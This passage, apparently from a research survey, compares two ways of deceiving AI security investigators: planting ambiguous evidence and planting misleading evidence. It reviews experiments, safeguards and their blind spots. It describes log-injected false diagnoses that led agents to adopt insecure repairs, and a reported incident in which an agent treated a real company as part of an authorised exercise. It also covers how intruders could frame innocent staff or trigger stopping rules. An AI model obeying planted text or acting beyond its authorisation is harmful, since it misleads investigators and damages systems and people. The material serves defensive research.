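Hu and colleagues next looked for the posts that contributed most to the false belief. They showed each post on its own to six small models and measured how much it raised the odds that the model would call the rumour true. Then they removed the most influential post from the full series and compared the result with that of removing another post at random. They used 223 series about 37 rumours, all of which had already misled a different model.

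On average, the odds were about 15 times lower after removing the most influential post than after removing a random one. The effect was tiny in the smallest DeepSeek model and more than 2,000-fold in the largest Qwen model.

The effect on verdicts was smaller. Removing the most influential post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the series, compared with 4.8% for a random post. The models had initially judged the false story true in only about 60% of the series, so removing the most influential post reversed about a quarter of the verdicts it could have reversed.

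The payroll arithmetic gives a similar result. If the investigator rejects one of the three planted records against the clerk, the other two still give a probability of 0.74 that she is responsible, unless finding a false record makes it doubt them too.

When the researchers took the influential posts out of their stories and inserted them into 349 series of ordinary reports about the same events, average belief in the rumours barely changed. A post's influence depended on the posts around it, so a filter that examined posts one at a time could easily misjudge them.

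The researchers also looked for a sign in the models' responses that would reveal a misleading story. They measured how much the posts in a series differed in their individual influence. A randomly chosen misleading series scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 72% of the time. But the ordinary series were loose collections of reports rather than stories with a conclusion, so the higher scores may not have been a sign of deception.

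For a fairer comparison, the researchers invented small worlds in which they knew every fact, and wrote stories whose conclusions followed from the fragments. The sign no longer distinguished misleading stories from valid ones. In one model the valid stories scored higher than the misleading ones, and in another the two were about equal. An alarm that caught 73% to 100% of the misleading stories, depending on the model, would also have gone off for 81% to 100% of the valid ones.

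Heuer's warning about coherence applies here. A record that only suggests a conclusion can seem almost as convincing as one that proves it, so an investigator can't tell them apart by how convincing they seem. The investigator has to ask what would follow if the record were accurate. An airport's notice that it has closed would, if accurate, establish the closure, but accurate reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers would not, however many there were.

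### From tweets to intrusion records

Intrusion records have similar gaps. A log may show that the clerk's account logged in at 02:10 and that the payroll export began at 02:14, but not that the same person did both. In the Twitter examples, models made unsupported assumptions about the order of events, the meaning of a number and people's intentions. An investigator has to work out such things in almost every case.

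Hu and colleagues cite a security incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026. A Claude agent in an authorised exercise decided that a real company was part of the exercise, because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and the agent could reach its systems from the exercise network. Both observations were true, but neither meant that the company had given permission. Agents that deal with real computer systems can make this error even when, as here, nobody has arranged the evidence to mislead them.

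An intruder would have less control than the researchers, who decided everything the model read and in what order, and could write persuasive prose. Much telemetry consists of fixed fields that leave no room for persuasive wording, and an agent chooses which records to look up. Most importantly, the models in the experiment couldn't search for evidence against the story.

In other ways an intruder would have an advantage. An intruder can mix false records with true ones, while the researchers used only true statements. The agent may also do some of the selecting itself, since a search for the clerk's name returns fragments about her in time order, much like the series the editor produced. For these reasons the acceptance rates don't show how often an intruder could frame a clerk, but the habit behind them could well appear in an investigation.

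### A red herring in an economics exam

Models can also give wrong answers when they have all the information they need. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring. The red herring was a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but changed neither the problem nor its answer. Each model answered every version five times.

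The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the answers looked almost as good as before.

| Share of answers | Without the red herring | With the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contained an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
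| Answer followed from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

A supervisor who checked only that a report was complete and that its conclusion followed from its argument would notice almost nothing wrong. Monitoring the model's effort wouldn't help either, because the models used about as many tokens as before and answered about 12% faster when they weren't asked to explain. A-type deception should show up as extra searches and a larger bill, but a diversion like this one might not.

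The red herring reduced accuracy most on the problems that the models had rated easiest. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the easiest quarter and by 6.1 points on the hardest. This is partly because the models often failed the hardest problems even without the red herring, so they had fewer right answers to lose. Still, an organisation that reserves human review for the cases its agent finds difficult would miss many of these errors.

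Models that reason before answering were more accurate overall, but the red herring still lowered their accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode, a difference that could be chance. With the red herring present, the reasoning models' answers were slightly less consistent between runs, and the other models' answers were slightly more consistent. Both changes were below two points on a 100-point scale, so rerunning an investigation would be an unreliable way to expose the error.

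Akimitsu's red herring didn't favour any particular wrong answer, so it wasn't M-type deception in the strict sense. The models chose the wrong answer themselves. Such a red herring would be enough for an intruder who only wants the investigator to be wrong, and the intruder could use it without knowing whom the investigator is likely to suspect.

### False diagnoses in system logs

Pasquini and colleagues, from RSAC Labs and George Mason University, tested agents that do much the same work as an automated investigator. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, looked for the root cause of faults in computer systems and proposed or carried out repairs. An outsider with no special access made the system log errors containing text the outsider had chosen. The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a repair that would make the system less secure.

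In the researchers' most detailed example, the agent checked network errors, lost network traffic and memory use before it reached the log with the planted text. It then reported the false cause and adopted the harmful repair. There is no reason for an error log to contain advice about repairs, so the entry should have made the agent suspicious. According to Pasquini and colleagues, agents ignored this oddity in most cases.

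The agent even added to the false diagnosis by finding the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and citing it in its report. The version number was correct but didn't show that the server had caused the errors. A human reader could easily take this detail as a sign that the agent had checked the diagnosis independently.

People also tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work. Breitinger and colleagues therefore count an error as a successful attack even if the model hedges, unless its warning is specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. By this standard, the wrong diagnosis would still have counted as a successful attack if the model had vaguely remarked that the web server was only the probable cause.

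The planted text combined false evidence (the stated cause) with an implied instruction (the recommended repair). An agent might adopt the repair because it accepts the stated cause, or because the repair is a quick way to finish the task. Pasquini and colleagues emphasise the second possibility, and compare the planted text to a shortcut that a task-driven agent readily takes.

When the researchers planted ordinary instructions without a plausible diagnosis, the agents usually flagged them as suspicious, so the diagnosis apparently made the agents less suspicious of the advice. To measure the effect of false evidence alone, an experimenter would have to plant the diagnosis without the repair and count how often agents still reported it.

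### Comments that claim the code is safe

The best evidence that models can resist a false claim comes from code review. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of code, each with one security flaw, and asked eight models to find the flaws. Thornton then left the code unchanged but added comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already audited and approved it.

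| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with false comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In 48 cases across all eight models, a model missed a flaw only when the false comments were present, and in 53 it found a flaw only when they were present. With 773 comparisons, an average effect of more than a few points is unlikely.

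Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 of the samples, such as detailed records of a review with named reviewers. These worked no better than the simpler comments. However, the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in these samples when there were no comments, so the samples may have been too easy to show an effect.

Some of the comments claimed that the code was safe and also told the model not to report the flaw. The models therefore resisted a mixture of false claims and instructions, unlike the agents in the study of system logs. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, so the models could have resisted partly because they were ready to report flaws everywhere, which would make them much less useful as reviewers.

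He wrote the comments in advance and never adjusted them to a particular model. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that comments tailored to the code do consistently lead models to drop correct warnings.

### Assertions and unfinished stories

The models in Thornton's test mostly ignored an explicit false claim, while those in the Twitter test mostly accepted false claims that nobody had stated. Model strength doesn't explain the difference. Thornton's test included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are stronger than anything Hu and colleagues tested, but the comments also didn't fool Llama 3.3 70B or the small DeepSeek coding model, which are not especially strong.

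Thornton thinks the models could check the comments against the code. If a comment describes a database query as safe and the next line shows that it isn't, the model can detect the contradiction. He contrasts this with tests on scientific peer review, where judgements are more subjective and planted instructions have biased models' reviews up to 100% of the time. In the Twitter test, no post contained the claim that Merabet was the first victim, so there was no such claim to check against the other posts, and nothing in the posts contradicted the idea.

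One of Thornton's samples fits this explanation. In it, a comment caused three models to miss a flaw in a multi-step permission check, where no single line reveals the problem. No other comment misled more than one model, so this is only weak evidence.

The investigator can also doubt the honesty of whoever made an assertion. If it reads in a note on the payroll server that the clerk ran the export, it has reason to ask who wrote the note. But if it works this out from three genuine records, it may not think to ask where the idea came from, because it reached the conclusion itself.

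Being suspicious of the records limited the damage from forged ones, but it is useless against a false story made of true records. Suppose that one innocent employee in five logged in late that week, one in five copied a large file, and one in five had quarrelled with a manager. If these things are independent, an innocent employee has a 1 in 125 chance of matching all three. A clerk who matches them therefore looks very guilty, but in a company with 100 innocent employees, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them matches. Checking the three records won't clear her, because they are all genuine. The investigator has to take into account that somebody, possibly the investigator itself, picked her out of 100 people because she matched.

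But the difference between stating and suggesting can't be the whole explanation, because the planted diagnosis in the system logs was stated outright and the agents believed it. It answered the question they were working on, and the evidence against it wasn't in the same log entry. To reject it, an agent would have had to test whether the web server could have caused the errors.

The economics exam is harder to reconcile with Thornton's explanation. The models had all the information they needed to dismiss the red herring, but it still reduced their number of correct answers by about a fifth. Perhaps they can easily check a claim that contradicts the code, but find it harder to recognize that a passage is true but irrelevant. A record of a clerk's genuine late login is also true but irrelevant.

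Models may resist false claims mainly when they can see the contradiction. If so, a wide search should protect an investigator from a frame-up better than longer reasoning does, because only a search can find contradicting evidence such as the clerk's flight booking.

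## Do safeguards against one kind leave an opening for the other?

The most obvious way to protect an investigator from a frame-up is to make it demand more certainty before it names anyone. In the payroll case, the planted records raised the investigator's probability that the clerk was responsible to 0.93, so an investigator that required 0.95 would have abstained instead of accusing her. But it would also have abstained before the intruder planted anything, when it gave the true explanation a probability of 0.70. If the investigator instead always names the most probable explanation, the A-type deception fails, because the true explanation is still the most probable at 0.32, but the M-type deception leads it to accuse the clerk.

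A safeguard that only changes how sure the investigator has to be will therefore reduce one failure and increase the other. Improving the evidence, or how the investigator reads it, could reduce both failures. Several existing systems do some of each, but none of their tests includes an intruder who plants several competing explanations.

### Stopping when the evidence runs out

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs attacks from damaged logs. The system starts from two known events, such as a break-in at a web server and a later connection to an outside address, and looks for the chain of events between them.

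1. A language model proposes the next link, drawing on a library of known attack techniques. It can describe a program, file or connection, but it can't supply the identifying details that would tie the link to a real record.
2. A fixed program rejects malformed proposals and searches for a matching record in a source the attacker hasn't tampered with. For a network connection, the addresses and ports must be the same and the times must be close.
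3. A link with a match costs nothing. A link without one has a cost, which is higher if the link resembles no known technique or if its timing is unusual.
4. The costs add up along the chain. When they exceed a budget, the system abandons the chain, and if it has no chain left it reports insufficient evidence.
5. The report separates matched links from unmatched ones, which it labels as leads.

The researchers set the budget by removing single links from records of harmless activity and having the system reconstruct them. They chose the limit that 99% of these reconstructions stayed within, and allowed somewhat more for longer chains.

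In 40 staged attacks where the attackers also interfered with the logs, an ordinary agent with the same model and equivalent search tools produced an impossible link in 61.5% of its chains, such as a program running before the computer had finished writing it to disk. HunterAgent did so in 6.4%. Of the links HunterAgent reported, 91% were real, compared with 46% for the ordinary agent. It also found slightly more of the real links, 83% compared with 78%. Across all the datasets, HunterAgent took an average of 43 seconds per investigation, compared with 185 for the ordinary agent. So at this level of damage to the logs, the safeguard reduced false certainty without making the system less informative.

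Much of the benefit came from the fixed checker. When Zhao and colleagues had the model criticise its own proposals instead, 28.6% of chains contained an impossible link.

The budget, however, does behave like a threshold. With no limit, only 46% of the reported links were real, no better than with the ordinary agent. With a tighter limit, the system found only 51% of the real links. Despite this trade-off, HunterAgent could improve on both measures because the ordinary agent was so far from the best setting.

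The researchers also tested the system on public recordings of 11 attacks on Windows computers, with different kinds of interference.

| Interference | Reported links that were real | Real links found | Chains with an impossible link | Investigations that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of logs missing | 93.1% | 88.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 30% missing (the default) | 90.4% | 81.5% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
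| 50% missing | 87.2% | 59.8% | 9.9% | 70.1% |
| 70% missing | 84.0% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 95.7% |
| Default, plus forged network records | 81.7% | 80.4% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Default, plus half of one source's program-start records dropped | 80.8% | 47.2% | 14.7% | 68.5% |

With 70% of the logs missing, the system halted in 95.7% of investigations, and most of what it did report was still correct. Halting helps keep the report accurate, but it doesn't necessarily protect the company. An intruder who can delete enough logs can stop almost every investigation without inventing any suspects, and so cause the delay that A-type deception aims for.

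Forged records, by contrast, mainly led to false links. In a small-scale M-type deception, the researchers injected network records, amounting to 5% of a day's traffic, that matched links that had never happened. The share of reported links that were false nearly doubled, from 9.6% to 18.3%, while the share of investigations that halted rose by less than two percentage points. The budget couldn't help because a forged match doesn't use any of it.

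HunterAgent has not been tested against A-type deception, but its design suggests a problem. It stops when links have no matching records, and it has no rule for conflicting evidence. If the intruder planted a matching record for every link to each of the four payroll suspects, the system would have no reason to stop and could return four conflicting chains, all marked as verified.

### A higher bar for closing a case

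Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, their redesigned triage system, around the unequal consequences of the two possible errors. One agent plans the searches, and an ordinary program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. After at most five searches, the agent must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it. A challenger then looks for contradictions and gaps. It sees the verdict and the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to adopt the same assumptions. A judge then decides or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

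The judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to pass an alert to a human. To close an alert, it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a search thorough enough that finding nothing justifies closing it.

AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five approaches on ALERT-BENCH. Unlike the other approaches, it ran more searches before closing an alert (4.8 on average) than before passing one on (2.3). It passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, close to the 18.0% that really were attacks. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it passed on were false alarms, so in this test, guarding against wrongly closed alerts didn't give analysts many doubtful ones to review.

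The challenger and the judge probably did little to reduce missed attacks, though. The judge overruled the first agent 31 times in 1,247 alerts, each time correctly cancelling a false alarm. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full system each caught 50, while the extra agents reduced false alarms from five to one. Most of the fall in missed attacks therefore seems to have come from how the first agent gathered and recorded its evidence.

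The same test gives some evidence of a trade-off. When the challenger made the final decision, with no judge, the system caught one more attack but raised nine false alarms instead of one. An agent whose job is to find fault will also find it in harmless alerts, so a judge is needed to decide which objections matter.

One of the judge's corrections shows how this could go wrong against an intruder. The first agent saw seven logins to one account within three minutes and was 95% confident of an attack. The challenger pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert. But an intruder with the password and a foothold inside the network would also produce no failed logins and no logins from outside, and the challenger would then be arguing for the false story.

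AIDA has no "don't know" verdict. This matters less in triage than elsewhere, because passing an alert to a human serves a similar purpose. But ambiguous evidence could easily meet neither of the judge's standards, firm proof of an attack or an innocent explanation. The judge can order more searches, but it must choose a verdict in the third round. With GPT-4.1 it never ordered a second round, so how it behaves when forced to choose is unknown. Tsegai and colleagues planted no false evidence of either kind.

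### Requiring one record that proves the conclusion

Hu and colleagues built a safeguard called Grounded Monitor against the narrative overfitting they had found in their Twitter experiment. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a model sorts the posts into those that would prove it if they were accurate, those that only make it more plausible, those that count against it and those that are irrelevant.

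The monitor subtracts the number of posts against a claim from the number in favour, then divides by half the total number of posts, rounded up. It raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5 and no single post would prove the claim. With seven posts, two more in favour than against is enough to reach that threshold. The agent then receives a warning that nothing it has read establishes the claim, with advice to answer "uncertain" instead of "true".

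Four small models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims with and without this help. Their accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original stories and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on versions the researchers had regenerated with fictional names.

The scoring makes these gains look better than they are. Both "false" and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour, but only "true" counted as correct for a true claim. Since about two-thirds of the claims were rumours, an agent that answered "uncertain" to everything would have scored 66.4%. The models using the monitor scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the versions with fictional names. Some of the improvement may come from accepting fewer claims. The models also couldn't answer "uncertain" without the monitor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being allowed to abstain.

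True conclusions that depend on several records are the main difficulty. The monitor found a post that would prove the claim in only 38.8% of the true cases, and in two of the eight true cases that required some inference. Hu and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's rapid descent, which a reader can establish only by comparing altitude readings from different times. The posts promoted true claims about as strongly as they promoted rumours, so the alarm presumably went off for most of the true claims that no single post could prove.

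In the payroll case, the investigator has to combine a login from an unfamiliar address, the clerk's flight booking and the time of the export to conclude that an outsider used a stolen password. No single record proves this correct conclusion, so the monitor would advise the investigator to treat it as unverified. A forged note naming the clerk as the person who ran the export would pass, because the monitor assumes each record is accurate and checks only what follows from it. The monitor therefore helps against a frame-up that relies on insinuation, but does little if the frame-up includes an explicit false statement.

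The experiment tested only misleading stories. With A-type deception, the monitor might fail to raise an alarm just when doubt was appropriate. Because it examines one conclusion at a time, records implicating the contractor could count as evidence against the clerk's guilt and keep her score below the alarm level. Hu and colleagues suggest a version, not yet built, that would list a conclusion's premises, match each to a record and check the steps between them. This version would help with true conclusions drawn from several records.

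### Keeping rival explanations open

Two systems for diagnosing ordinary technical faults compare several explanations, as Heuer advises. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each explanation into smaller claims. Specialised agents then judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system ranks first the explanation whose support most exceeds its contradiction, but it keeps a record of the rivals, the unresolved conflicts and the checks that might settle them. An investigation can end as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence or stalled.

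On 66 real incidents in a large data centre, JustDiag scored 57.7 on average, against 51.0 for the same system without this record-keeping. The scores came from a model that compared the answers with engineers' own accounts. JustDiag completed 62 of the cases instead of 65 and took 457 seconds on average instead of 316. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, with better answers but a little more indecision and 45% more time.

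One of the stalled cases involved a surge of connections, a heavily loaded machine and signs of storage trouble. The simpler system attributed the problem to the disk and closed the case. JustDiag's leading explanation was an overloaded application, but it kept two alternatives and named the missing check that would distinguish between them, so whoever took over would have known where to look next.

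Keeping more rival explanations open can make an investigation slower and its answers worse, which is what an A-type deceiver hopes to achieve by adding suspects. In a test on ten incidents, JustDiag took 449 seconds when it considered two explanations and 1,213 seconds when it considered four. Its answer score fell from 63.6 to 53.2, although the quality of its documented reasoning improved. Bi and colleagues chose the number of explanations themselves and planted no false evidence. Ten incidents are also too few for much confidence.

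*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents SIA, a system that interviews the owner of a faulty machine. One part conducts the interview and forms its own diagnosis. Another keeps a weighted list of possible causes. A third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause, or distinguish between two competing ones, and asks the owner about it. If the owner doesn't know, the weights don't change, so SIA doesn't mistake an empty search for evidence.

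On 100 problems from technical forums, SIA considered nine causes on average and scored 79.2 out of 100. A rival method considered 21 and scored 61.5, though it would have scored 84.0 had it always chosen its best candidate. An investigator that was similarly poor at choosing among causes would gain little from a thorough search after an A-type deception.

SIA's final answer has to name one cause, so its tests can't show whether ambiguity would leave it undecided. Ten cases did test a mild form of misleading deception, in which the owner suggested a plausible wrong cause. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and SIA adopted the suggestion twice. SIA has a rule against counting a user's guess as an observation, but the rule wouldn't cover a forged log entry, which would look like an observation.

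SIA also limits how far one answer can shift its weights, to at most a factor of two between any two causes. The weights alone don't decide SIA's final diagnosis, but applying the limit to the payroll numbers shows the trade-off. The three planted records then raise the clerk's probability from 0.10 to 0.47 instead of 0.93, while the true explanation has a probability of 0.41. Neither reaches the 0.6 threshold, so the investigator abstains instead of accusing her. It then finds her flight booking. Without the limit, that record would raise the true explanation's probability to 0.68, and the investigator would name the outsider. With the limit, the booking also counts only as a factor of two, so the probability reaches 0.54 and the investigator abstains again.

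### Forged records that agree

All of these systems rely on records confirming one another, which doesn't protect them if the intruder controls every record, as the British controlled Germany's spies. HunterAgent assumes that at least one independent source is beyond the attacker's control, but it accepts a link as soon as it finds a single matching record. Requiring two matches from different sources would make forgery harder, but the system would also stop more often when records are missing.

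Suppose there are two sources, and the intruder has a 30% chance of forging a convincing record in each. Suppose also that a real event has a 70% chance of leaving a usable record in each, and that all these chances are independent. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rule | False links accepted | True links accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A match in either source | 51% | 91% |
| A match in both sources | 9% | 49% |

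The stricter rule stops most forgeries but also rejects just over half of the true links. It especially hinders an A-type deceiver, who has to get several false leads past it. The chance that false links to three innocent suspects all survive is below one in 1,000. But the intruder may not need them, because losing half of the true links may already leave the investigator unable to answer.

If the same administrator's password gives access to both sources, an intruder who can forge one record can forge the other. Both rules then accept 30% of the false links, and the stricter one still loses the true links it abstains on, so the company gains nothing from the safeguard. Separate control of the sources therefore matters more than how many there are. The suspicion formula leads to the same conclusion, because it limits the strength of agreeing records according to how likely it is that one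 person could have forged them all.

More reviewers don't solve this if they all read the same records. In a second test, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. The first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found nothing but the original alert. The challenger and the judge saw the same limited evidence and agreed with the first agent. Forged records that were consistent with one another would give a challenger even less to object to.

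### When is it right to stop?

The losses assumed earlier for the payroll case, 10 for a wrong answer and 4 for no answer, give a rough test of whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Turning a wrong answer into an abstention reduces the loss by 6, while turning a right answer into an abstention increases it by 4. The company gains as long as the safeguard removes fewer than three right answers for every two wrong answers it prevents.

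If the attack is still spreading and giving no answer counts as a loss of 8, the same safeguard reduces the loss by only 2 each time it prevents a wrong answer and adds 8 each time it suppresses a right one. To be worth using, it would have to prevent more than four wrong answers for every right one it suppressed. A stopping rule that is sensible for reconstructing last month's theft could therefore be a bad one for an attack still under way.

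Stopping is also more useful if the missing evidence exists and somebody can get it. JustDiag's stalled case ended with a specific check for an engineer to carry out. A report that only lists four suspects and recommends further investigation gives the deceiver the delay he wanted. Similarly, in Reese's game, the target should wait only if it is likely to discover the truth in time.

An intruder who knows the stopping rule can also try to trigger it. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) start from the opposite worry, that attackers will make telemetry ambiguous so that automated defences overreact. Their system refers a case to a person when its aggressive and cautious policies disagree. That should prevent some rash actions, but an attacker who can make telemetry ambiguous could presumably also make the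 policies disagree and fill the human reviewers' queue.

An investigator that can't name the culprit can still recommend measures that work whoever it was. In the A-type version of the payroll case, the company could block further exports and reset the passwords of the clerk, the contractor and the administrator while the investigation continued. This would inconvenience at least two innocent people for a day, but it would also shut out the outsider, who is using one of those passwords. The outsider would have gained almost nothing from confusing the investigator, so the deception would have failed by Daniel and Herbig's standard of benefit.

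## How could the two kinds be compared fairly?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives the same investigators both kinds of planted evidence in the same cases. The distinction is familiar in computer security. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), a survey of network defenses, uses it to classify deception techniques but doesn't show which kind works better.

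### The nearest experiments

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes half of the experiment. Its researchers wrote 100 questions about invented business records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier, although no single document named it. The researchers added one false document to a second version of each task, such as a trade review that named a different supplier.

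Four of the five models did well without the false document. When it was present, they switched to its answer on 73% to 98% of the questions they had got right without it. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. The model also made 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of supporting records for 16% of the questions instead of 45%. This fits the prediction that a convincing false answer makes an investigator stop early. To complete the comparison, the test would also need a version with several false documents that each named a different supplier.

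Researchers have compared different deceptions against language-model attackers, but not A-type with M-type. In *Perry* (2025), an attacking agent stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of ten under each of three decoy strategies. These results are not enough to rank the strategies, and they are only weak evidence that decoys helped. If decoys had no effect, two successes in 20 trials would both fall in the same group of ten almost half the time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger test that found no significant difference between its two deception setups.

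### Why results from separate studies can't be ranked

Comparing the rate of wrong answers in a study of false evidence with the rate in a study of ambiguity is not a sound way to decide which deception is more effective. The follow-up tests in *DRNOISE*, which all used GPT-5.4 and the same questions, show why.

| Form of the test | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|
| False claim in a trade review | 84.0% |
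| False claim in an official audit report | 82.7% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 54.3% |
| Trade review, but a true document also states the right answer | 35.8% |
| Trade review, with all the records supplied and no searching needed | 8.0% |

The rate ranged from 8% to 84% even though the type of deception never changed. A gap between an A-type study and an M-type study could easily come from study design choices other than the type of deception.

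The studies also grade different things. Tsegai and colleagues graded whether an agent closed an alert or passed it on, while other tests grade answers to specific questions about an attack. Anand and colleagues found that changing the prompt or log format could help one model and hurt another, and they caution against using their test to rank models without checking for this.

### Four versions of one case

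A fair comparison would hold the case constant and change only the planted records. Invented cases make this possible because the experimenter knows the true cause and the models can't remember it from training. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents that an agent could search.

For the payroll theft, the four versions could be:

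1. Clean. The investigator sees the ordinary records and the real traces of the outsider.
2. Irrelevant noise. The experimenter adds three records that implicate nobody, such as printer errors.
3. A-type. The experimenter adds three false records, one each against the clerk, the contractor and the administrator.
4. M-type. The experimenter adds three false records against the clerk.

The noise version measures how much harm comes merely from having more to read. *DiagChain* (2026) describes a test of attack reconstruction that already varies the amount of noise across 69 scenarios. Xiao and Yu's results support using such a control. They gave agents a record of ten earlier searches that had led nowhere. Without any history, Qwen3-Next always moved on to a productive line of search. It did so 23.5% of the time with the dead-end history and 87% of the time with an equally long history of neutral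 searches. So 13 points of the drop came from the added history and 63.5 from the dead end.

The experimenter can make the false records equally plausible by using the same three records in both deceptive versions and changing only the names. For example, a large file copy would implicate the clerk in one version and the contractor in the other. The innocent suspects should also swap roles between cases, because models may accuse clerks more readily than contractors.

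People should then check the results, and they may reject many cases. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for medical diagnosis, with weak and strong misleading findings matched by type, direction and format. Three reviewers checked whether the original decisive finding still settled each diagnosis at the same point. They all agreed on only 553 of 1,050 cases, and the researchers used 318.

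The order of the records matters too. When Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer, nine of ten models became more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The planted records therefore need to appear in the same positions in both versions.

Records that the intruder couldn't alter should be identical in every version and equally easy to find. Zhao and colleagues similarly used a program to apply four kinds of tampering to the same attack recordings. For the attacks they staged themselves, they established what had happened from a separate logger that none of the tested systems could read.

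Using the same number of records for both kinds of deception is only one way to make the comparison fair. It shows which kind does more harm per record, but an intruder may care more about harm per hour of work, and a convincing A-type deception might take longer to arrange. A second experiment could assign each kind to a different team and give both teams the same amount of time to build the best deception they can.

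### Searches and contradicting evidence

To test thoroughness, the experimenter would vary the number of searches. Raising the limit may not be enough if investigators stop early, and *DRNOISE* includes a calculation of this effect. If an investigator needs three more steps to disprove a false answer and has a 10% chance of stopping before each one, it will stop too early 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), however many searches it is allowed. So there should be at least three settings: a limit of five searches, a limit of 20, and a requirement to make 20 before giving a verdict.

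The experimenter would also include or remove a record that contradicts the planted evidence. A record that points directly to the outsider, such as the login provider's note that the connection came from an unknown device, would be a better choice than the clerk's flight booking, which clears only one of the three innocent suspects in the A-type version. In the earlier arithmetic, one such direct record was enough to identify the outsider after either deception.

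Without that record, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the investigator reasoned badly, because even a perfect reasoner who took the three records at face value would blame the clerk. These cases measure how much harm the deception does when the investigator can't determine the truth, while the cases with the record measure whether the investigator can recover from the deception.

Some additional cases should have a guilty clerk and three genuine records against her, to catch agents that suspect a frame-up everywhere.

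### What to record

The investigator must be allowed to decline to answer, and should know roughly how much a wrong answer and a missing answer would each harm the company. The experimenter can then record seven outcomes.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| True cause named | The report commits to the real explanation, even if it expresses some doubt |
| Wrong cause named | The report commits to any other explanation, planted or not |
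| Abstention | The report gives no leading explanation and calls the evidence insufficient |
| True cause kept | The real explanation is one of the investigator's top two, whatever the verdict |
| Confidence | The probability that the investigator gives each explanation |
| Cost | Searches, tokens and money used |
| Delay | Time from the alert to the verdict |

A fair comparison should count wrong answers and abstentions separately. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents pooled their evidence while one of them lied. Adding observers who had no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the false answer but no more likely to agree on the right one; they became unsure instead. If only wrong answers were counted, adding observers would look like a success.

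Declining to answer can also make a model look resistant. In the test by Xiao and Yu, GLM-5 had the smallest clear response to document order, but it declined to choose an answer in 89% of its trials, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 5.

Including the true cause in a list of candidates is much easier than singling it out. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports that in one set of system faults, the faulty component was among the candidates 99% of the time but had the highest anomaly score only 8% of the time. Those scores came from the data given to a model rather than from its answers, but an investigator could also list the true cause and fail to single it out. The limit of two names matters because an investigator could otherwise always include the culprit by listing everybody.

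Logging whether the investigator opened the contradicting record is also useful, but it can't replace the verdict as a measure. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading explanation, MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened such evidence only 1.5 points more often.

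### How costs can reverse the ranking

Suppose the experiment gave these invented results. After A-type deception, investigators name the true cause in 30% of cases, name a wrong one in 30% and abstain in 40%, taking six hours on average. After M-type deception, the figures are 45%, 45% and 10%, and the average time is two hours.

| Costs | Average loss, A-type | Average loss, M-type |
|---|---|---|
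| Wrong answer 10, no answer 4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Wrong answer 10, no answer 8 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Wrong answer 10, no answer 4, each hour 0.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

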